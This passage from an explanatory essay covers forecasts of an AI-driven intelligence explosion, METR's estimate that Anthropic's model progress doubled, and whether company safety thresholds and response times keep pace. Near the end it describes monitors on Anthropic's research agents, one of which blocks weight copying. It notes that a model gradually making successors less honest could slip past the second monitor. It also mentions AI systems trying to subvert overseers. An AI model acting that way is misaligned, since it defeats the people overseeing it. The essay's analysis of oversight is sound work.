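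Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, as Whitfill and Wu's less favourable estimate implies, the initial speed-up might be much smaller than 8 and r would matter less. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Adding better chips and more of them

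Holding compute fixed simplifies the simulation, but AI could also help design better chips and build more factories and power stations. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill compared these loops in another 2025 paper, Three Types of Intelligence Explosion. They very roughly estimated that better software could multiply effective compute by 10¹³ before reaching its limits, better chip technology by a further factor of about 10⁶, and producing more chips by a further factor of about 10⁵ with the energy available on Earth.

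If the estimates are roughly right, software has the most room to grow and can change fastest, since a company can install a new program in minutes. New chip designs take months to manufacture, and factories take years to build. An explosion that needed all three loops would therefore start more slowly. It would also involve many companies and countries, much as Hanson expected.

The slower loops could still matter within a few years. In the December 2025 model, Eli Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so in less than three. In his own forecast, he raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more mostly because the model omits the possibility that AI would speed up the design and production of hardware.

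### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which produced both that model and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion. The model divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, human researchers have become obsolete and AI improves itself.

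Coding becomes less important in the later stages, because a company with unlimited programmers still has limited compute for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Whether the third stage accelerates therefore depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. This is the same comparison that underlies r, with the quality of researchers in place of their number. In the model's fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough on their own to sustain the acceleration, and superintelligence follows within months. In others, progress slows and AI needs more compute to improve further.

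To get dates, the model also needs an estimate of how far away the first stage is. It originally extrapolated METR's time horizons to the task length that would correspond to fully automated coding. Nobody knew what that length was, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it might not be finite. They preferred a newer method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, after two years they would be nine times as fast as without AI.

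Forecasts from this family of models changed a lot in 2026. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified eight-parameter version that put the automation of 99% of AI research in about 2032. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August update changed little.

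Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, which is about four-fifths of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. This speedup also came five months earlier than in AI 2027.

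All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define its arrival as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo was previously the most confident of them, giving a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

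Lifland and colleagues checked this in several ways:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
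| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods in the first three rows assume no further acceleration, so they may underestimate the speed of a takeoff. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Several of the methods also use evidence from the same company, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems.

For the last method, the forecasters ran the model with many random combinations of settings and kept only the runs in which AI's effect in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI tends to be already about as good as a typical human researcher at choosing experiments, and feedback then completes the takeoff within months. When the forecasters also required the effect to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

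Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if the model is basically right and only its settings were off. But when an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, the model itself may be missing something. The runs that survive filtering would then match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes and reached no firm conclusion.

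Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that compute for experiments might be what is missing. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute, which would also speed up progress. One model implies that if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli expects the extra compute to matter about as much as the AI. If each contributed equally to a doubling, AI's part would be a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7.

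He also objects to the step from the superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research can't show whether the resulting AI will be good at law or management, where useful data may be much harder to collect. And if feedback inside companies already decided who was ahead, Google DeepMind should have had more trouble catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI than it did with its new models that autumn. These are good reasons to doubt the forecast for AI that beats all experts, but they count less against the forecast for the superhuman researcher, which concerns only AI research.

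The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts more of the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in acceleration can change the dates a lot. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If the superhuman researcher were three years away at the old pace, a speed-up of 3 would bring it in November 2027 and a speed-up of 1.3 in early 2029, assuming no further acceleration.

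## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and which thresholds call for action?

The forecasts that moved to 2027 are based largely on one outside investigation of one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR called it highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

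### How METR reached its estimate

METR's team put in the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

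Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR looked at how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen. Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, gives the two slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. That makes recent progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

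Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos, from April 2026, was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that it was. The unreleased models also account for most of the difference between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

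When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Or the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their early scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said this evidence could help other developers go faster.

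Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A better reason to trust the result is that it went against people's earlier forecasts. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

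METR found that most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project and that it might be missing some.

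### Why 45 times as much code isn't 45 times as much research

Some of Anthropic's own figures show increases far larger than a doubling. In June the company said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. According to the securities filing for the company's stock-market listing, the share was over 90% by September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

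In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what such figures mean for research productivity. The latest figure at the time was an eightfold rise over the 2021–2024 average. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and their other work combine according to a Cobb–Douglas production function. If AI helps only with coding, a researcher who produces M times as much code is M^0.5 times as productive overall, or about 2.8 times for M = 8.

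Research also needs compute, which AI coding doesn't supply. Greenblatt has suggested that research speed rises roughly with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. If researchers became 2.8 times as productive, research would then be about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). An eightfold rise in code would therefore less than double research speed, even if every line were as useful as before.

Kwa found that the 2.8 figure hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of research work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers should spend the time they save on other work, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive, which frees up a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they should spend more time coding, and a much smaller hourly gain is enough.

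But they cancel out only when the rise is close to eightfold. The next table shows the results of the same equations with the later figure. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but now between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

| σ | Researcher's productivity with 8 times the code | With 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The more dramatic number is less informative because it could reflect a gain of anywhere from fourfold to twelvefold. The first row also requires each hour of coding to be about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe.

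Lines of code also vary in how much work they represent. In a METR trial from early 2025, open-source developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per completed task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and productivity rises 2.1-fold. People also ask AI for code they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa still thought AI coding had probably more than doubled researchers' productivity, with 2.5-fold as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagreed. Anthropic reported that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, a case of Amdahl's law.

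### How much of the research does AI do?

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At the level where AI "leads", a person makes a general request, Claude does most of the work and the person approves the result. According to Globaia, the share of work at this level rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at that level or the one below it, where AI and people collaborate, and none was fully automated.

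Claude did the rating, and Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff's exactly in 59% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

The 26% figure is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the tasks that Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because Claude's share may leave out the steps that delay the rest. Epoch's own ratings for leading AI companies suggest that AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide the compute.

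Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, reasoned in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She started from METR's doubling and asked how much faster the researchers must have become. An example from Anthropic's safety policy illustrates her argument. Suppose that compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the normal progress means two such years in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

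Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers and experiments. If the two count equally and the compute for experiments grows as usual, researchers have to work 3² = 9 times as fast to triple the pace of progress. Cotra's range was 4 to 9. She then raised her estimate to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She meant that each researcher does ten days' work per day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

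Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, and Cotra thought the match was surprisingly good. But relying heavily on the figure would be a mistake, because people are bad at judging such gains.

In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. A later METR survey distinguished speed from value because someone may use AI to finish a task ten times as fast even if the task was hardly worth doing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had earlier thought a claim of a fourfold gain at Anthropic was very unlikely to be true in Cotra's strict sense.

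### A single jump or a loop?

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, that isn't evidence of runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a point on Epoch's index takes about 15% more software efficiency. If a point on AECI is worth the same, 15 points a year means effective efficiency doubles every four months, and 29 points a year means it doubles every two months. Growth at either rate is exponential, since p can stay at 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p while k doubles.

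In runaway growth, by contrast, the slope on AECI would keep rising because of the earlier gains. METR's two slopes, one for each side of October 2025, can't show whether the slope has continued to rise since then. According to Globaia, if the speed-up was a single lasting jump, 2027 would bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it is a feedback loop, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth. Writers at the newsletter Scheme have suggested that one unusually large training run could have caused the jump, and that the real speed-up is a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation.

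It could take months to find out who is right. A lasting jump implies a gain of about 29 points on Epoch's index in a year, and a loop that delivers four and a half years' progress implies about 67. If the loop's pace rises by a steady percentage, the two predictions differ by only about 1.5 points after three months, and Epoch's scores can shift by a few points whenever it recalculates the index. After six months the difference is about seven points, which should be visible, but by then the loop would be running at twice today's pace.

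Even a rising slope would not be strong evidence of a self-improvement loop unless AI's contribution kept growing while staff and compute grew at their usual rates. METR had the data to examine this for one company over one year, but readers of the published report do not have that data.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models, including the danger that they will automate research. METR has twice reviewed the material on automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought the report's evidence was too weak to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

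The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

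The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

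Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that the company observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would have had without significant help from AI, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline rate must come from at least three generations of models, so that it doesn't rest on one slow year.

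OpenAI and Google DeepMind use other thresholds. The table gives OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both versions predate the acceleration that METR measured.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Speed multiple | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can replace all researchers, or progress doubles with AI as a plausible cause | 2, observed or expected | Stronger security and monitoring, a risk report, and outside review if the public version is heavily redacted |
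| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5, observed | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI | "Substantially" | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale use inside the company |

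A company that progressed at METR's estimated pace would have reached Anthropic's speed threshold but would still be far from OpenAI's. Of the thresholds in the table, only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt.

Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July policy lists much stronger protections that the whole industry should have by this point, such as security against the best-resourced states and good evidence that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to all of these alone. It promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

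Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that, based on METR's evidence, the company had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's estimate. The policy requires the same actions whether the judgement rests on forecasts or observations.

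### Would the triggers leave enough time?

Anthropic's announcement gives a rare real example of part of the response time τ. According to METR, the company may already have crossed the line with the models of 15 July. If so, 118 days passed before the company said so. At 29 points a year, AECI would have risen by about nine points in that time. With a doubling every two months, effective efficiency would have grown nearly fourfold. The 118 days cover only noticing the problem and agreeing that it exists, not slowing development.

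The policy's own deadlines are somewhat shorter. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and it asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report. If these steps follow one another, they take about two months, long enough for efficiency to double once at the current pace. If nobody recognises the change until the next regular report, which may be six months away, the process takes about seven months and efficiency grows roughly elevenfold. That delay may be tolerable while people still do most of the important research, but it would be much less so if the pace doubled again.

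OpenAI's speed test would restrain development more strongly, but it takes effect later. In OpenAI's example, a fivefold speed-up means that a generation of model improvement takes about four weeks, and this pace must last for several months before the rule applies. If the wait is three months, about three more generations arrive in that time. If efficiency doubled every four months at the 2024 pace, it would double every 24 days at five times that pace and grow about thirteenfold during the wait. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if someone recognised that a system had reached that level.

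Google DeepMind's wording leaves the timing to the judgement of whoever applies it. The threshold can't be met until AI has already accelerated progress, but it could still be met early if the company counted a small speed-up as substantial.

Of these triggers, only Anthropic's explicitly counts an expected speed-up. Its main advantage should be that a company that correctly foresees a doubling has time to prepare for it. But the recent record of such forecasts is poor. Greenblatt, METR's own team and the AI Futures Project all expected less acceleration than METR later estimated, and Anthropic announced its expectation only after an outside evaluator had concluded that the doubling had probably happened. A trigger based on expectations gives extra time to prepare only if someone is willing to act on a forecast before the data confirm it.

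Automatic systems can respond to some dangers much faster than committees can. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used research platform, according to Globaia. A live monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. It is meant to prevent fast and irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). People review the blocked actions within a week. A second monitor looks for slower harms and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

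The first monitor cuts the response time to almost nothing for actions it identifies as dangerous. The second relies on software to choose the right transcript from every 2,000 that are flagged. If a model gradually made its successors less honest, the evidence might be in the 1,999 transcripts the software didn't choose.

### Proposals for reporting and slowing

In September, 22 researchers published a white paper on what governments should do before AI can automate its own development. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they considered an explosion in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. They stressed that this was far from certain, since a shortage of compute, diminishing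 returns or slow training runs could prevent it. But they warned that "the window for action may close" once it began.

Their proposals address different parts of the response time. Mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators would help governments notice a problem sooner. Safety requirements agreed in advance would leave less to decide in an emergency. The paper also calls for ways to pause or slow automated research, which most of the company thresholds lack. In June, Anthropic similarly called for a mechanism that would let companies in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. It argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead.

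Experts disagree about what the growing use of AI in research means, which makes it hard to decide what companies should report. At a workshop described in Toner, Beers and colleagues' *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, some saw it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Figures on code or tasks won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them to rise.

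*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how the research budget is split between capital and labour, and how often AI systems try to subvert their overseers. Unlike benchmark scores, these would help show whether oversight is keeping up. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If these evaluators stay permanently, they could notice changes sooner. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, and at the current pace efficiency would have more than doubled in that time.

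If companies reported their generation times, as Ord suggests, the reports would fill a gap in METR's findings by showing whether faster progress comes from larger gains per generation or from shorter generations. Suppose a company used to finish a new generation every six months, gaining 7.5 AECI points each time. It could double its pace by gaining 15 points every six months or 7.5 every three. Either way, AECI would rise by 30 points a year. In the first case, evaluators would have as long as before to study each model, but each would be a larger jump in capability beyond the models they had already studied. In the second, the jumps would be no larger than before, but a thirteen-week response would take a whole generation instead of half of one.

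Generation times would also help regulators distinguish a one-time jump in pace from a loop that keeps accelerating. If they fell from six months to three and stayed there, and each generation brought the same gain, growth would be exponential at the new rate. If they fell to three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, regulators would see a warning that a yearly average could hide. The reports would have to cover models in internal use, because much of METR's evidence came from unreleased models. They would also have to be more frequent than new generations. Anthropic publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, so at OpenAI's critical pace of one generation every four weeks, three to six generations would arrive between reports.
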